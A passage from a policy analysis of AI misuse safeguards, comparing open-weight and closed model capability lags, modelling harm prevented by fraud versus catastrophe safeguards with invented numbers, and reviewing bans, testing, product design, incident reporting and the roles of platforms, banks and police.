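Laboratories can reasonably leave recycled footage to others because they have little leverage over it, but low leverage is a poor reason to neglect sexual images or long-running scams.

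### Where blocked users go

People blocked by one company can use another company's model or download one. How much this weakens a laboratory's safeguards depends on how far downloadable models trail the best closed ones.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October 2026 by the research organisation Epoch AI, compares models' hacking ability using an Epoch AI index. GLM-5.3, the best downloadable model on the index, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, ran its own hacking tasks and simulated attacks on company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the gap was six to ten months for most of 2025 and has since narrowed. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI considers the network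 results weaker evidence than the hacking tasks.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag in general ability by counting the days from when a public closed model first reached the downloadable model's score to 3 December 2026. Measured this way, the lag grows every day until a better downloadable model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model hadn't changed.

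| Measured by | Ability | Downloadable model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo, the best American model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |

The laboratories may have stronger models that they haven't released, so the true gap could be larger. But the gap hardly matters for everyday deception, because polishing a scammer's message or generating an image of a fake crowd doesn't need the best model of the past six months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within about a year, so a criminal doesn't need a server to run them.

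People who can switch models don't always do so. Workers in the scam compounds used VPNs to reach ChatGPT instead of turning to Chinese models, so a ban inconveniences such criminals. Grok's casual users had little reason to install anything.

Substitution also weakens safeguards against disasters, because a determined attacker can wait six months for a substitute. The delay helps only if defenders use it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Software companies can fix flaws in months, though Verizon found that many organisations are slow to install the fixes. Defences against a new disease usually take much longer, so a short delay may protect less against a biological attack than against a cyberattack.

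### When past shares mislead

Records of past misuse describe older models. The Decoder reports a study by Lyptus Research that measured the hacking tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a person. That time rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for the best models of early 2026, and since 2024 it has doubled every 5.7 months. One of those models, GPT-5.3 Codex, went from about 3 hours to 10.5 when the researchers let it process five times as much text. Cyberattacks were about 1 percent of Marchal and colleagues' cases, which end in March 2024, and a laboratory's priorities based on that figure would have been badly out of date two years later.

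More capable AI doesn't always cause more harm, however. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. Lambert points out that an attacker would still have to get victims to visit a malicious website. Picture and video generators have improved a great deal, yet AI's share of the fact-checks in EDMO's series has stopped growing, and deepfake scams are still rare in Hong Kong. The argument from rapid change is therefore much stronger for hacking than for fake media.

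### A worked comparison

The arguments about leverage and substitution fit into one formula:

harm prevented = total harm × share passing through the laboratory's models × share the safeguard stops × share of blocked users who do not switch

The table applies it to fraud and to a rare catastrophe for one imaginary laboratory. All the numbers are invented. The catastrophe's total harm is its annual probability multiplied by the loss it would cause.

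| Step | Fraud | Rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm a year | $20 billion | 0.1% × $500 billion = $500 million |
| Share passing through the laboratory's models | 10% | 50% |
| Share the safeguard stops | 20% | 50% |
| Share of blocked users who do not switch | 30% | 40% |
| Harm prevented a year | $120 million | $50 million |

On these numbers the fraud safeguard does more than twice as much good, measured by the losses each safeguard would prevent. People sometimes compare the catastrophe's whole $500 million with the $120 million of fraud prevented. That reverses the ranking, but it unfairly assumes that the laboratory could prevent every catastrophe and only a little of the fraud.

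The probability of the catastrophe is the assumption most likely to change which safeguard ranks first. At 0.24 percent a year the two safeguards are equal, and at 1 percent the catastrophe safeguard prevents $500 million in expected losses. In the earlier example, five groups with a model's help added 0.5 percent, which puts the catastrophe safeguard first, but two such groups would add 0.2 percent, which puts the fraud safeguard first. Ruling out a rate of 0.24 percent from the record alone would take about 1,250 years without a catastrophe. The probability could also rise as models become more capable. If it rose fourfold in a year, from 0.1 to 0.4 percent, the catastrophe safeguard would replace the fraud safeguard in first place.

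The last step in the fraud estimate matters almost as much. "Switching" has to include going back to methods without AI, because a scammer who loses access to a model can still call people without it. In the earlier voice-cloning example, 570 of the 600 victims would have paid anyway, so blocking the tool would have prevented only 5 percent of the harm. If 5 percent replaced the 30 percent in the table, the fraud safeguard would prevent $20 million in harm, less than half of what the other safeguard prevents. The two safeguards would prevent the same amount if the figure were 12.5 percent.

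Laboratories usually decide where to assign the next engineer, not whether to have a safeguard. Suppose more work would let each safeguard stop another five percentage points of misuse. The gain would be $30 million for fraud and $5 million for the catastrophe, and preventing the catastrophe would take priority only if its probability exceeded 0.6 percent. A laboratory that already guards well against disasters may therefore gain more by working on fraud, unless the same improvement takes much less work for the catastrophe safeguard.

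The formula assigns a monetary value to deaths but leaves out humiliation, so it would undervalue work on sexual images. It also stops being useful if the loss is large enough. Anthropic's policy covers threats to human existence, and with a loss of that size even a tiny probability outweighs all fraud. Incident data would then be unnecessary for setting priorities, and anyone who rejects that reasoning has to say how large a loss the calculation may include.

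### Tests, bans, product design and reporting

Testing before release suits abilities that could do irreversible harm the first time someone misuses them, because monitoring would come too late. The tests should compare a new model with the best downloadable one and with the tools of 2021, or the laboratory can't tell how much its release adds. Counting refusals isn't enough to test for fraud. The experiment by Gressel and colleagues, in which volunteers chatted with a disguised AI for a week, comes closer to measuring the harm, but such tests need many participants, which makes them slow and expensive.

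Account enforcement fits fraud and propaganda better, because investigators can spot patterns over several weeks that no single request reveals. They could do more if companies shared what they learn about banned users, since Anthropic and OpenAI each found signs of the same Russian organisation in separate campaigns. Joint bans would also leave those users fewer services to switch to. The same teams catch spies and hackers, so some of their work addresses both common and rare harms.

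Product changes can work within days and mainly stop people who act on impulse. A company can decide whether its tool publishes results automatically, whether it draws real people and whether it makes realistic images of ballots. Marchal and colleagues support restricting particular abilities where the risk is high and other measures fall short.

Incident reporting would supply the numbers the formula lacks. Marchal and colleagues suggest a shared collection of anonymised cases, like the one American aviation uses for safety data. The collection would be most useful if companies also reported how many requests they refused and accounts they banned for each kind of harm, including the kinds where they found little. The FBI could also ask victims on its complaint form which tool the criminal seemed to use, although many wouldn't know.

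### Platforms, banks and police

Most low-tech manipulation doesn't use an AI laboratory's systems, but much of it relies on a social network, a phone company or a bank. Platforms can remove a scam advert or a network of fake accounts without finding out whether AI made the content. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan note that large platforms have long removed networks of scammers, though some arguably spend too little on it. Platforms have a weak incentive to remove scam adverts when they earn money from them, as Meta reportedly did.

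A bank can interrupt a fraud by delaying an unusual transfer and asking the customer about it, whether the criminal cloned a voice, hired an actor or sent an email. Companies can check their own payments in the same way. In the Arup case, a call to the finance chief on a known number would probably have exposed the fake meeting. These checks also slow down legitimate payments, so they are best suited to large or unusual ones.

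Regulators and police also have rules that don't depend on the technology. The Federal Communications Commission runs tiplines for illegal automated calls and enforces its rules whether or not the caller uses AI. Marchal and colleagues recommend "prebunking", which means showing the public common tricks in advance. This can cover false captions as easily as deepfakes.

Laboratories can give police account records, which are missing from victims' complaints, for the account used to write the messages. Those records help only if a police force has the staff to follow them up.
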